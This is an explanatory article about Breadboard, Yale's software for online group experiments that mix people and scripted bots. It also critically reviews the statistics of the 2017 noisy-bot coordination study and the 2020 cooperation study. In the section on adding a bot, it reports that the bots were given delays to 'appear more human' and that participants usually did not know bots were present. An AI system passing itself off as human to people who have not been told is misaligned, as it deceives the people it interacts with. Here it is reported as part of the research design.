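# Breadboard: The Software Behind Nicholas Christakis's Experiments with Humans and Bots

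## What Breadboard is and how it puts bots among people

Breadboard is software for running group experiments over the internet. The Human Nature Lab at Yale University, which the sociologist and physician Nicholas Christakis directs, created it and offers it to other researchers. A team using Breadboard can recruit a few dozen strangers, link them in a network of the team's own design, have them play a game together for money and record their moves. It can also fill some of the places in that network with bots, meaning players that a program written by the researchers controls. A group made up of people and bots is a hybrid group. (Google has an AI project of the same name, which is unrelated.)

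Mark McKnight, who has worked with Christakis since 2009, is in charge of developing the Human Nature Lab's software, according to *Mark McKnight*, a profile on the website of WISE, an education forum in Qatar. The lab's public page for the software, *Breadboard* (2016), is dated February 29, 2016, and other researchers cite the software with that year. The lab seems to have had a working version well before then. It ran the first sessions of its color-matching experiment, published in 2017, on Breadboard in March 2015, and it lists a 2011 study of cooperation under "Breadboard Software" among its publications.

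Most social science outside psychology relies on observing people, because researchers can't assign people their friends, or build twenty copies of a village and change one thing in half of them. The Human Nature Lab's *Experiments with Online Networks* takes up a question that the sociologist Morris Zelditch asked in 1969: "Can you really study an army in a laboratory?" The lab answers that you can, by creating small, temporary societies of real people online, which researchers can recreate many times with one feature changed. The lab counts more than 20,000 participants so far.

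In a Breadboard experiment, the network is the pattern of who can interact with whom. Each player is a node, and a tie links two players. A player's neighbors are the players she is directly tied to, and her degree is the number of ties she has. A central player has a high degree and a peripheral player a low one. A session is one group playing one experiment from start to finish. A condition is one version of the experiment, such as "no bots" or "bots that act at random 10% of the time". Researchers have to count their evidence in sessions because people who play together influence one another, so a session with twenty players is one observation of how a group behaves.

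### The graph and the script

Breadboard keeps the network in the computer's memory as a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. The researcher writes a script, a short program that works on this graph. In the scripting language, g stands for the graph, g.V for all players and g.E for all ties, according to the lab's manual, the *Language Reference*, last edited in July 2019. A few words of script can give every player a score of 100, or add 100 points to the score of everyone tied to a particular player.

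A second object, called `a`, assigns players their choices. Each choice has a label, which appears on a button in the player's browser, and a piece of code that runs when she clicks the button. One example in the manual is a game with two buttons, "Cooperate" and "Defect". Clicking "Cooperate" subtracts a fixed amount from the player's score for each neighbor she has and adds another fixed amount to each neighbor's score. Clicking "Defect" leaves all scores unchanged.

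The manual's sample instructions for players set the cost of cooperating at 50 points per neighbor and the benefit to each neighbor at 100. If everyone has four neighbors, a player who cooperates gives up 200 points and her neighbors gain 400 in total. If everyone cooperates, each player gains a net 200 points in the round, but whatever the others do, each would do 200 points better by defecting. A dozen or so lines of script are therefore enough to set up a conflict between the group's interest and each member's. The code behind a button can also make or break ties between players, so games can let people choose their partners during play.

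The researcher can attach an event to any choice. An event is a name and some data that Breadboard adds to the experiment's records whenever a player makes that choice. A separate command records facts that don't come from a player's action, such as the costs and benefits at the start of the game.

Players can see different things. A script can give any player or tie a property, then override it with a private value that only one person sees. In the manual's example, the script publicly marks every player as not being a spy, then picks one at random and privately marks that player as a spy. Only that player sees the private mark, so the others still see her as not being a spy. This is useful because experimenters often want to study what people know about each other. For *Resource sharing in technologically defined social networks*, the lab recruited 1,800 people in 2016 to play a sharing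 game on Breadboard. Participants could see their neighbors' wealth in one condition, how many ties their neighbors had in another, and neither in the third.

The rest of the design helps researchers work quickly. They write instructions in a separate text editor, with numbered gaps for the script to fill, so the same tutorial page can serve a game in which cooperating costs 50 points and another in which it costs 80. The README, the introductory file to the Human Nature Lab's *breadboard* code, also lists a live picture of the network and a window for typing commands that alter the network or the experiment. Researchers can test a change to the script immediately, without rebuilding and reinstalling the program.

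### Adding a bot

A researcher can add bots to a game with one line of script. The manual's example, `g.addAI(a, 20, aiBehavior)`, adds 20 bots to the graph. Here `a` is the object that assigns choices, and `aiBehavior` is the name of a block of code, written by the researcher, that runs whenever a bot has a choice to make. If the researcher leaves out `aiBehavior`, the bots choose at random.

The manual's sample bot behavior is very simple. The code checks that the bot has at least one choice, then waits for a random time between 1,000 and 3,999 milliseconds. After the wait, it reads the bot's list of choices, picks one with equal probability for each, and submits it.

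The lab gives two reasons for the delay. It helps prevent race conditions, which are errors that can occur when several pieces of code work on the same data at nearly the same moment, as they could if twenty bots answered at once, and the result depends on which finishes first. The delay also makes the bot "appear more human". In most of the lab's sessions with bots, participants did not know that bots were present, and a neighbor who always responded instantly would soon look odd. For the color-matching experiment, the researchers timed 142 people clicking a button to match a color, found that most needed between one and two seconds, and set the bots' decision time at 1.5 seconds.

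Breadboard makes people and bots interchangeable by giving both the same list of choices. Both are nodes in the same graph. A person's browser displays the list as buttons, while a bot's code reads it as data. Once either has chosen, the same code runs, with the same effect on scores and ties, and the neighbors see the same result. The researcher can therefore turn an all-human game into a hybrid one without rewriting the rules. In the color-matching experiment, groups without bots had 20 people, and groups with bots had 17 people and three bots. Both kinds of group did the same task on networks generated in the same way.

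A bot added this way picks from a menu, so the command suits games made of buttons (choose a color, give or keep) and is not much help for games that depend on conversation. The command doesn't limit a bot to the information a person in the same position would have. The bot's code is part of the researcher's script, which has access to the whole graph, so a bot reacts only to its immediate neighbors if someone wrote it to do so. Anyone reading about such an experiment should check what information the bots had, since a bot with access to the entire network is a very different teammate from one limited to four neighbors.

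The Human Nature Lab wants its bots to be simple. In *Hybrid Systems of Humans and AI Agents*, it says it is less interested in "super-smart AI to replace human cognition" than in "dumb AI" to supplement the way people interact with each other. The lab asks whether a few crude agents, placed among people, can help them solve collective problems that they handle badly by themselves. Using a rule that fits into a few lines also lets the experimenters know exactly what they have added to the group, and they can change one number in the rule and run the experiment again.

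### One session, from recruitment to payment

The lab recruits participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for short paid tasks. Employers post tasks with a price, and workers preview them, accept the ones they like, and get paid through the site. Around 2011, typical tasks, such as labeling images, paid one to ten cents each. A half-hour game that pays a few dollars is unusual there. Breadboard can post the job itself, and the lab writes on Breadboard's wiki that a large group can assemble within minutes.

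In the color-matching experiment, where each player had to end up with a different color from all her neighbors, workers next took a color test. They had to click whichever of five buttons matched a picture, and those who could not do this in three trials were dismissed. They then did a tutorial with a one-minute practice game against three dummy players, and answered three questions about the rules and the pay. Workers who got any question wrong were also dismissed. Each question had only two possible answers, so a worker who guessed on all three had a one in eight chance of passing.

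At 690 seconds after the start of the tutorial, a "Ready" button appeared on every remaining worker's screen at the same moment. The game began 30 seconds later, excluding anyone who had not clicked. It needed exactly 20 or 17 people, depending on the condition, so the software dropped any extra players at random, and the game did not run if too few had clicked. The game lasted at most five minutes, and players then rated how satisfied they were with their own actions, their neighbors' actions and those of the players they could not see.

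Each player earned $2 for turning up, plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank the longer the group took and fell to zero if the group had not solved the problem in five minutes. Breadboard generates the form workers use to submit the task, which includes the bonus amount and, where needed, a tag for why a worker finished early, such as a failed test or too many players. The researchers also used workers' Mechanical Turk IDs to keep anyone from playing in a second session.

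Players therefore spend twelve minutes preparing for at most five minutes of play. Some of that time goes to ordinary instruction, but the fixed clock and the "Ready" button are there to make everyone start together. Survey respondents can answer at different times over a week. In a network game, each person's next move depends on what her neighbors have just done, so an absent player spoils the game for everyone connected to her. An assistant in a physical laboratory can start everyone at once, but people online accept the task at different times, read the instructions at different speeds, and can leave unnoticed.

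### Suri and Watts's artificial players

Two researchers at Yahoo! had already met these difficulties and put artificial players into networks of people on the web. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) reports 113 experiments on Mechanical Turk, the main ones with 24 players in a network. Posting the job was not enough to fill 24 places, because people got tired of sitting in a virtual waiting room and left. So Suri and Watts ran smaller games first, invited those players to sign up for more, and built up a panel of 152 people who knew the rules. The evening before a day of experiments, they sent the panel the starting times, and the first 24 to log in and pass a quiz played.

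Some players still dropped out partway through, and in effect an automatic player replaced them. The software repeated the player's last contribution or, if she had made none, entered either the minimum or the maximum at random.

Suri and Watts also added artificial players on purpose. In their game, players contributed to a common pool. In 30 of the experiments, a computer played four of the 24 positions without participants being told, and gave either the maximum in every round or nothing in every round. The 20 people contributed more than people in all-human groups did when the artificial players were generous, and less when they were selfish. A further 20 experiments tested whether generosity would spread through the network. The four generous players sat in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had one for a neighbor and others were two steps away. Generosity spread only to direct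 neighbors. People two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given without artificial players.

Later experiments on Breadboard use the same method: researchers control what a few players do and measure what changes around them. Early online experiments often needed a good deal of custom programming, and little of it could be reused in the next study. Breadboard reduced this work by providing the network, buttons, bots, records, recruiting and payment forms, while researchers write the rules of their own game.

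How much work Breadboard saves depends on the researcher's coding experience. Almaatouq, Becker and colleagues, including Watts, introduce a competing platform in *Empirica* (2021). They rank Breadboard among the "excellent options" for people with little or no coding experience, and add that it restricts how researchers can design the players' screens. The praise looks too generous, because the examples in Breadboard's manual are code, with loops and functions, and a social scientist who had never programmed would probably need help with them. The criticism of the screen design is fair, although researchers can restyle the buttons and write their own pages of text.

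### Who uses it

The lab was Breadboard's heaviest user in the years around the release. For *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* alone, it recruited 4,348 people through Breadboard between 2016 and 2018, in groups of up to 60.

Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023) also used Breadboard, at Carnegie Mellon and Cornell, for *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*. Hirokazu Shirado had earlier run the color-matching experiment with Christakis. The sessions took place in May and June 2022, with 496 people in 120 networks. Five players stood in a line, each tied only to the players next to them. In each round, a player received 30 units that she could give to her neighbors, and she earned only what they gave her. In most conditions a bot replaced one of the five people, and in some of these the bot never gave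 anything.

People in groups with this useless bot in the middle of the line were more satisfied with the game than people in all-human groups. This was probably because the players on either side gave up on the bot and turned to their other neighbors, leaving two pairs of people sharing with each other. When the bot was one place from the middle, people were less satisfied, since the person at the end of the line had nobody else to deal with. Shirado and colleagues had registered both predictions in advance, which strengthens the evidence. But each condition had only 15 to 19 sessions, and both results only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, on a one-sided test.

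In 2026, the Human Nature Lab still offers Breadboard under *Tools* on its website, and in April the software was listed first among the lab's public projects on GitHub. It is unclear whether anyone is still developing it, and a manual last edited in 2019 suggests that development may have stopped. Researchers who want to mix people and bots now have other tools. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) used an open-source platform called oTree to place one bot in each group of three people. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) presents a platform on which AI participants can chat with people and act on shared work.

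## The 2017 color-matching experiment

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether a few bots that sometimes act at random can help a group of people solve a problem together. Every player on the 20-node network chose green, orange or purple, could change color at any time, and saw only her own color and her neighbors'. Neighbors with the same color were in conflict, and the group had five minutes to eliminate all conflicts. The bonus depended on the whole group's speed, so players gained nothing by resolving only their own conflicts.

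The game comes from *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006), in which University of Pennsylvania undergraduates played on networks of 38 nodes and solved 31 of 38 games. Six of the seven failures came on networks grown by preferential attachment, in which each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many ties. Shirado and Christakis used this difficult kind of network and built a new one for every session. They added nodes one at a time with two ties each, which gave a few players six or more neighbors and many players two or three.

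Many of the students told Kearns and colleagues that they had sometimes created a conflict on purpose, even though a conflict-free color was available, because the group seemed stuck and they wanted to shake it up. The records contain 181 such moves. Kearns and colleagues compared them to the random moves that some computer algorithms add to escape from a poor solution. Shirado and Christakis used bots to make moves of this kind.

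### How a group gets stuck

Suppose A and B are neighbors and both are green. Each also has one orange neighbor and one purple neighbor. If A switches to orange or purple, she will no longer be in conflict with B, but she will be in conflict with another neighbor instead. B is in the same position, so neither gains by changing color. Everyone else may be free of conflicts and have no reason to change either, so the group can stay like this until time runs out.

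Now let A's orange neighbor, C, be a bot whose only other neighbor is green. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot in this experiment picks one of the three colors at random with a probability equal to its noise level. Otherwise it takes the color least common among its neighbors, and keeps its current color if no other is less common.

With no noise, C stays orange as long as its neighbors stay green. With 10% noise, C has a 1/10 times 1/3, or 1/30, chance of turning purple at each decision, so the change takes 30 decisions on average, or about 45 seconds. C still has no conflicts after turning purple, since both its neighbors are green. But A no longer has an orange neighbor, so she can switch to orange and end her conflict with B.

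C can also help by making a mistake. It is as likely to turn green as purple, and if it turns green, A sees two green neighbors, one purple and no orange. She then has 1.5 seconds before C's next decision, just about enough time to click. If she switches to orange in that time, C will have one orange neighbor and one green one, and its ordinary rule will make it turn purple.

Noise can also delay a solution, because the game ends only when the entire network is free of conflicts at once, and a noisy bot that has settled on a harmless color will eventually leave it. At 10% noise, each bot does this about every 22 seconds. At 30%, each does it about every 7.5 seconds, so three bots together disturb the network about every 2.5 seconds. A bot with many neighbors disrupts the network most, because a random color is likely to clash with several of them.

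### The 11 conditions and their results

Shirado and Christakis gave the three bots in each hybrid group 0%, 10% or 30% noise and placed them on the three most central nodes, the three most peripheral, or three chosen at random, making nine conditions. They also ran sessions with humans only, and sessions in which three central nodes each kept a fixed color from a known solution to that network. There were 30 sessions with humans only and 20 in each of the other ten conditions, totaling 230 sessions and 4,000 people.

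| Condition | Sessions solved | Median time (seconds) | P, compared with humans only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans only | 20 of 30 | 232.4 | |
| Random position, 0% noise | 9 of 20 | 300.0 | 0.257 |
| Random position, 10% noise | 11 of 20 | 269.1 | 0.560 |
| Random position, 30% noise | 10 of 20 | 297.3 | 0.362 |
| Central, 0% noise | 12 of 20 | 170.6 | 0.827 |
| Central, 10% noise | 17 of 20 | 103.1 | 0.015 |
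| Central, 30% noise | 10 of 20 | 298.1 | 0.350 |
| Peripheral, 0% noise | 10 of 20 | 267.2 | 0.517 |
| Peripheral, 10% noise | 13 of 20 | 159.3 | 0.579 |
| Peripheral, 30% noise | 14 of 20 | 70.6 | 0.285 |
| Central, fixed colors | 18 of 20 | 133.1 | not reported |

(Unsolved sessions count as 300 seconds. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the bots had no effect. It comes from a log-rank test, which compares how quickly sessions get solved over the whole five minutes.)

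The main finding is that groups with central bots and 10% noise solved 17 of 20 games, with a median time less than half that of people alone. They did about as well as the groups with fixed colors (P = 0.675 for the difference). Shirado and Christakis emphasize this because fixing three colors correctly requires knowing the whole network and a solution to it, while the bots reacted only to their neighbors.

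Bots in general did not help. Groups in the nine hybrid conditions solved 106 of 180 games (59%), compared with 67% for groups of people alone. Seven of the nine conditions fell below the human-only rate, though none of these individual shortfalls was significant. A bot without noise may remove something useful, because people are already noisy. In the human-only sessions, people who had the best color available to them still switched to a worse one at about 4% of their opportunities. The successful bots, which had 10% noise, were only a little more erratic than the people they replaced, making such a switch less than 7% of the time because a third of their random picks landed on the color they already had.

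Christakis (2019) wrote in *The Atlantic* article *How AI Will Rewire Us* that groups with mistake-prone bots "consistently outperformed" groups whose bots made no mistakes. This fairly describes the bots with 10% noise, which beat the error-free bots in all three positions on both games solved and median time. It is not true of the bots with 30% noise, which solved fewer games than error-free bots and took much longer when placed in the central position.

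### Effects on the people in the group

Shirado and Christakis argue that the bots also changed how people played with one another. When central bots had 10% noise, well-connected people made more moves that increased their own conflicts, and people at the edge of the network made fewer. Error-free central bots made the people around them play less randomly, and conflicts like the one between A and B lasted longer. Central bots with 30% noise unsettled everyone, including people at the edge.

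With 10% noise, groups spent less time in conflicts that no single player could resolve, even on ties between people who had no bot for a neighbor. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the measure is the total seconds such conflicts lasted, and a group that finishes in 100 seconds has less time to accumulate them than one that takes 230. The rate of errant moves doesn't have this problem, and it rose with the number of noisy bots a person was tied to. But some of that rise may come from mistimed clicks, where a person picks a free color just as a neighboring bot switches to it.

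In his *Economist* article *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI*, Christakis (2023) went further, writing that people "came to realise" that solving the problem for themselves and their neighbors wasn't necessarily best for the group. The experiment recorded clicks and satisfaction ratings, so it can't show what anyone realized. The bot's effect can also spread through the network without this insight. In the example above, A just takes a free color, which resolves B's conflict even though B has no tie to the bot.

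The noisier the bots next to them, the less satisfied people were with their neighbors' actions, even after Shirado and Christakis controlled for whether the group had solved the game. People preferred the bots with no noise, even though those bots did not measurably help them.

### How strong the evidence is

A result of P = 0.015 would be fairly good evidence from a single comparison, but Shirado and Christakis compared nine kinds of hybrid group with groups of people alone. With more comparisons, at least one is more likely to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a strict and common way to account for this, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. For nine comparisons the threshold is 0.0056, so the result is not significant after the correction.

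Before making the nine comparisons, however, Shirado and Christakis tested whether all ten sets of sessions (humans only and the nine hybrid conditions) could have the same underlying speed, and got P = 0.024. This test guards against mistaking noise for a pattern, although it doesn't identify which conditions differ. They also adjusted the main comparison for how hard each network was and got P = 0.005, which just passes the strict threshold. The adjustment is reasonable because each session had a new network, so some conditions could have had easier ones by chance.

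Shirado and Christakis measured difficulty by counting the correct colorings of each network, which ranged from 6 to 13,824. Jones and Winkeler (2026), in *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, object that this kind of count misses what makes coloring hard for groups whose members see only their neighbors. As a check, Shirado and Christakis also measured the average number of steps a simple random procedure needs to solve each network. The two measures agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.99), so the second adds little. Kearns and colleagues had also found that a similar procedure did comparatively well on preferential-attachment networks, which their students struggled with. Still, the number of colorings predicted how fast the 2017 groups finished (P < 0.001), so adjusting for it probably removed some real differences in difficulty.

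The evidence that the bots made groups faster is much stronger than the evidence that they helped more groups solve the game. Shirado and Christakis chose the number of sessions to detect a difference of at least 30% in the share of games solved. The actual difference was 18 percentage points, with 17 of 20 games solved with central bots at 10% noise and 20 of 30 without bots. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives P of about 0.2 for this difference. These bots probably speed groups up, but the true gain is likely to be smaller than 129 seconds, because the best of nine results is usually due partly to luck.

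The claims about where to put the bots have weaker support. Shirado and Christakis write that 10% noise, central position and the number of colorings each had a significant effect on completion time. In their model of the 180 hybrid sessions, P was 0.024 for 10% noise but 0.109 for central position, which is not significant by their standard.

In a larger version of the model, the combination of 10% noise and a central position does have a significant benefit (P = 0.019). The estimated hazard ratio, the factor by which the rate of solving is multiplied, is 1,063, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 359,000. These numbers are implausible because the estimate applies to a network with exactly one correct coloring. No such network exists, because swapping the three colors around turns any solution into six.

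The coefficients make more sense for networks like the ones people played on. With 24 correct colorings, they imply that central bots with 10% noise raise the rate of solving to about 4.7 times the rate with error-free central bots. With 336 colorings, the figure is about 0.8, so the advantage disappears. This is the basis for the claim that the bots help most when the problem is hard. The comparison is only between types of bots, because the model leaves out the sessions with humans only. The wide interval also suggests that 180 sessions are too few to estimate precisely an effect that depends on noise, position and difficulty together.

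Groups with peripheral bots at 30% noise had the lowest median time in the experiment, 70.6 seconds. Twelve of these 20 groups finished within 90 seconds, compared with nine of the groups with central 10%-noise bots. Six of the peripheral groups never finished, and the difference from people alone was not significant. The low median may well be luck, but a very noisy bot could plausibly be useful at the edge of a network. A player with two neighbors always has at least one free color out of three, so such a bot can usually repair a mistake at its next decision, and its random moves can still free a neighbor, as C's do in the example. With peripheral bots, the median time fell with each increase in noise, from 267 to 159 to 71 seconds, but the experiment is too small to establish or rule out that pattern.

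### When people knew about the bots

In 20 more sessions with 340 new people, Shirado and Christakis told participants that they were playing with bots and marked each bot with a "B" on the screen. They used central bots with 10% noise and the same 20 networks as in the unlabeled sessions. The typical solution time was 153.4 seconds with labels and 103.1 without. (They call these figures means, but 103.1 is the median of the unlabeled sessions.) The difference was not significant (P = 0.435), and they concluded that the bots still help when people know about them.

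The experiment doesn't establish the claim in Scientific American's *Pushy AI Bots Nudge Humans to Change Behavior* that telling people "made no difference". Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly conclude from a non-significant result that an effect is absent, when the study may just have been too small to detect it. To show that an effect is negligible, they have to decide how large a difference would matter and then test whether the data rule out a difference of that size. Shirado and Christakis report no such test.

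The 50-second gap is nearly two-fifths of the 129 seconds that the unlabeled bots saved. If labels really slowed groups down by 50 seconds, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about one time in eight. The labeled bots may still have helped, since 153 seconds is well below the 232 seconds for people alone, but Shirado and Christakis don't report a significance test for that difference in solution times. Their claim that the bots worked as well as fixed colors has the same weakness, because it also rests on a non-significant difference between two sets of 20 sessions.

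Two comments from participants suggest the labels did affect how some people played. One participant tried to work more with the people because they thought the bots more or less knew what they were doing. Another kept changing color so the bots could find one that suited their other neighbors.

### Gächter's commentary and later work

The economist Simon Gächter wrote *Occasional errors can benefit coordination* (2017), the commentary that *Nature* published alongside the experiment. He was less interested in bots as helpers than as stand-ins for people who are willing to try something new or disrupt things without fully understanding the situation. Researchers can't easily order a participant to be disruptive 10% of the time, but they can program a bot to do it and see how the population responds.

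Gächter also compared the color game with the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters each choose between a stag and a rabbit. Either can catch a rabbit alone, but they catch the stag only if both go for it. Hunting the stag is better for both but risky, and models in which players occasionally make mistakes predict that groups will end up hunting rabbits, the worse outcome. In the color game, mistakes can lead to a better outcome, and a local conflict doesn't in itself reduce anyone's pay, because pay depends only on the group's result.

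Real organizations often reward people for their own part of the work. Gächter suggested adding such local incentives to the game, since they might make people unwilling to give up a color that suits them. Kearns and colleagues had already tried something similar without bots, paying students in some games for the group's success and in others for having no conflict of their own. Nobody seems to have tested local incentives with noisy bots.

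No one seems to have published a replication with people or a reanalysis of the 2017 data. Other researchers still cite the result with few reservations. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review article, repeats that noisy central bots speed up coordination, especially on hard problems, even when people know about them. The review contrasts them with bots trained to imitate people, which made hybrid groups do worse than all-human groups in a game about forming teams. It suggests that simple random bots may be more useful than superficial imitations of humans.

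The closest follow-up, *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021), studied a two-color version with simulated players only. The smallest network in the study where players can get stuck has six nodes: two connected middle nodes, each with two outer neighbors. If the middle pair are both green and the outer four are orange, neither of the pair gains by switching. When all six players simply minimize their own conflicts from a random start, they get stuck 29 times in 120, or 24%.

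Jones and colleagues then made some of the players noisy. Suppose each player has a 15% chance of being noisy, which matches the three bots among 20 players in 2017. If noisy players act at random whether or not they have a conflict, as Shirado and Christakis's bots did, any of the six can break the deadlock, and the risk of staying stuck is about 9% under Jones and colleagues' formula. If they act at random only when they have a conflict, only the middle two can break it, and the risk is about 17%. This may explain how so few bots could make a difference, because a bot with no conflict of its own still moves now and then and can free a stuck neighbor.

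The simulations also suggest that the benefit depends on the network. On larger networks, always-noisy players helped when players had two neighbors on average and hurt when they had 20. The people in the 2017 experiment had an average of 3.7 neighbors.

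## The 2020 cooperation experiment

Everyone in the color-matching game wanted the same result, but many group problems are harder because each member does better by leaving the work to others. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested whether bots can help with this kind of problem. They ran 64 sessions on Breadboard between August and November 2018, each with 16 people, for a total of 1,024. Bots increased cooperation when they gave people chances to cut ties with players who had not cooperated, but made little difference when they simply set a good example.

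### The game

Shirado and Christakis used a public-goods game like the "Cooperate" and "Defect" example in Breadboard's manual, but with money. Each player started with $1. In each round, she chose to cooperate with all her neighbors or with none of them. Cooperating cost her 5 cents per neighbor and gave each neighbor 10 cents.

Suppose a player has five neighbors and three of them cooperate. She receives 30 cents from them whatever she does. She keeps all 30 if she defects but only 5 if she cooperates, because cooperating costs her 25 cents. But cooperating would give her neighbors 50 cents in total, so the group is 25 cents poorer when she defects. The game lasted 30 rounds, though players did not know when it would end. The average bonus was $9.50.

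The network began with 30% of all possible ties, chosen at random, which gave each player an average of 4.4 human neighbors. After each round, players saw what their neighbors had chosen. The software then picked 5% of all pairs of people at random, or about six pairs. One player in each pair could cut their tie, or create one if they had none, without the other's consent. Before deciding, that player saw whether the other person had just cooperated, how many neighbors that person had and how many of those were cooperators.

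### The bots' strategies and the results

The hybrid groups in the main experiment had 16 bots, one connected to each person, so no group could do better because its bots happened to have unusually generous neighbors. All the bots except the tit-for-tat bots cooperated in every round. The tit-for-tat bots cooperated in the first round and then copied their neighbor's previous choice. Three kinds of bot also made their neighbor an extra rewiring offer, which the neighbor could ignore.

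| Condition | The bot's offer to its neighbor | Cooperating at the start | Cooperating at the end | Change in odds per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans only | no bots | 65.1% | 36.4% | −13% |
| Always cooperate | none | graph only | graph only | −11% |
| Tit-for-tat | none | graph only | graph only | −12% |
| Random | make or cut a tie with a random player | 67.2% | 68.1% | −4% |
| Engaged | make a tie with someone who just cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% | −12% |
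| Disengaged | cut a tie with someone who just defected | 60.4% | 79.4% | +9% |

(Each condition had eight sessions. The odds are the chance that a person cooperates divided by the chance that she defects. The last column follows from a model that Shirado and Christakis fitted to people's decisions in all 30 rounds.)

Cooperation collapsed in groups without bots, as it usually does in such games. Bots that only cooperated or played tit-for-tat barely slowed the decline. Random offers kept cooperation roughly steady, and only the disengaged bots raised it.

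Shirado and Christakis write that the engaged strategy "considerably diminished" cooperation. Cooperation did fall from its starting level in those groups, but it fell just as fast in groups of people alone, so the engaged bots did not help and there is little sign that they did harm.

### Why cutting ties helped

Cutting a tie to a defector saves a cooperator 5 cents a round. The player with three cooperators among her five neighbors nets 5 cents by cooperating, and would net 15 if she dropped the two defectors. She could still get 30 by defecting, but that temptation wasn't the only influence on people's choices. They were more likely to cooperate when a larger share of their neighbors did, and less likely when they had more neighbors overall. Losing a defector raises the share of cooperators among a player's neighbors and leaves her with fewer neighbors, and both changes make her more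 likely to cooperate.

In the disengaged groups, cooperators ended up connected mostly to one another. Shirado and Christakis argue that these clusters made cooperation profitable. A cooperator with six cooperating neighbors nets 30 cents a round, while a defector with only two cooperating neighbors gets 20. Cooperators in these groups gradually came to earn more than defectors, which did not happen under any other strategy in the main experiment.

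Engaged bots put cooperators at a disadvantage. Anyone who accepts a tie to a cooperator gains 10 cents a round as long as the cooperation lasts, and the cooperator can't refuse the tie. If two more defectors connect to the player in the example, she loses 5 cents a round by cooperating.

The evidence on how neighbors affect cooperation is partly circular, because a person's own choices influence how her neighbors behave and who stays connected to her. Shirado and Christakis got similar estimates after controlling for each person's previous choice, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

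The share of people who cooperate is also an incomplete measure of how well a group does. A cooperator with six neighbors creates three times as much money as one with two. The disengaged bots at first left people with fewer ties, though by the last round the number had recovered to about the level of the human-only groups. Someone whom all the other people had dropped was still connected to her bot. If she paid 5 cents to cooperate with it, she counted as a cooperator even though no person benefited.

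### A single bot with a mixed strategy

In a second experiment, with 128 new people, Shirado and Christakis put one bot with five ties into each of eight groups. It always cooperated, and after each round it dealt with its neighbors by these rules:

1. If a neighbor had defected, the bot cut its tie to her and attached itself to a random player who had cooperated.
2. If a neighbor had cooperated but had a defector among her own neighbors, the bot offered her the chance to cut that tie. If there were several defectors, it picked one at random.
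3. If a neighbor and all her neighbors had cooperated, the bot offered her a tie to another cooperator.

Cooperation held up much better than in the human-only groups (P < 0.001), and cooperators again formed clusters. In the early rounds, the bot mainly looked for cooperative neighbors for itself. Later, more than half of its interventions introduced cooperators to each other, and it drifted to the edge of the network.

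Shirado and Christakis find it remarkable that introductions worked here after failing in the main experiment, and they credit the bot's ability to adapt to the situation. A simpler explanation is that the single bot made introductions only for people who had just cooperated, while engaged bots offered everyone, including defectors who would exploit it, a tie to a cooperator. Shirado and Christakis did not test a version of the single bot that made random offers, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the rules and how much from extra rewiring.

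The cooperation rate may also slightly overstate how much the single bot helped. A player with no neighbors made no choice in that round, so the rate would leave out a defector whom everyone had dropped.

### More offers or better targets

The 16 bots in the main experiment raised the number of rewiring offers from about six a round to about 22. Shirado and Christakis express this as an increase from 5% to 16% of possible ties. The random condition tests whether the disengaged groups did well just because people had more chances to change partners.

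Extra offers seem to explain most of the 43-point gap in cooperation between people alone and the disengaged groups. Groups with random offers ended at 68.1% cooperation, compared with 36.4% for people alone, a difference equal to nearly three-quarters of that gap. Choosing the right targets added another 11 points. The engaged bots also made offers, but their groups did no better than people alone, so the kind of offer matters too.

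However, comparing disengaged bots with random bots doesn't fully isolate the effect of the bots' choice of target. Disengaged bots only offered to cut ties, while random bots offered to make or cut them, and probably more often to make them, since 70% of pairs had no tie at the start. Having fewer ties might itself increase cooperation, since people with fewer neighbors cooperated more. No condition tested this with bots that offered to cut ties at random.

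Shirado and Christakis also write that all three strategies added the same number of offers. This seems to conflict with the disengaged rule, because when a bot's neighbor wasn't connected to any defectors, the bot had no tie to offer to cut. They don't explain what the bot did in that case.

### How local the bots' knowledge was

Shirado and Christakis describe the bots as using "only local knowledge". In *Network engineering using autonomous agents increases cooperation in human groups* (2020), published by the NOMIS Foundation, which helped fund the work, they call such agents "reformers" who are "simply acting locally". They contrast the bots with a central authority that can see and change the whole group, and suggest that people might achieve something similar to what the bots did.

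The word "local" fits the disengaged bots fairly well. Each was tied to one person and also had information about what that person's neighbors had chosen, two steps into the network. The word doesn't fit the engaged bots, which had to find a cooperator their neighbor wasn't tied to, or the single bot, which picked new neighbors from among the cooperators in the rest of the group. Both needed information about people they weren't connected to. A Breadboard script can easily supply this because it can read the entire graph, but no participant could search the group for cooperators.

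The bots could also create chances for others to rewire in every round, whereas a participant had to wait for the software to offer her a chance. The single bot could rewire its own ties as well. In this respect the bots resemble the friend suggestions on a social media site more than a member of the group. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), a study of AI planners, similarly gives the 2020 bots as an example of an external social planner. A person could imitate a disengaged bot by advising a friend to drop someone who takes advantage of her, but imitating the single bot would require knowing who in the whole group cooperates.

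### What eight sessions per condition can support

Cooperation in the disengaged groups rose from 60.4% to 79.4% (P = 0.020 in a test comparing each session's first and last rounds). With eight sessions, this implies a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 34 percentage points for the rise. These groups also happened to start below the main experiment's average starting level of 68.2%, and the bots can't have influenced anyone's first choice. Measured from that average, the rise is 11 points, so the evidence that the bots lifted cooperation above its natural starting level is weaker than it would seem from the 19-point rise.

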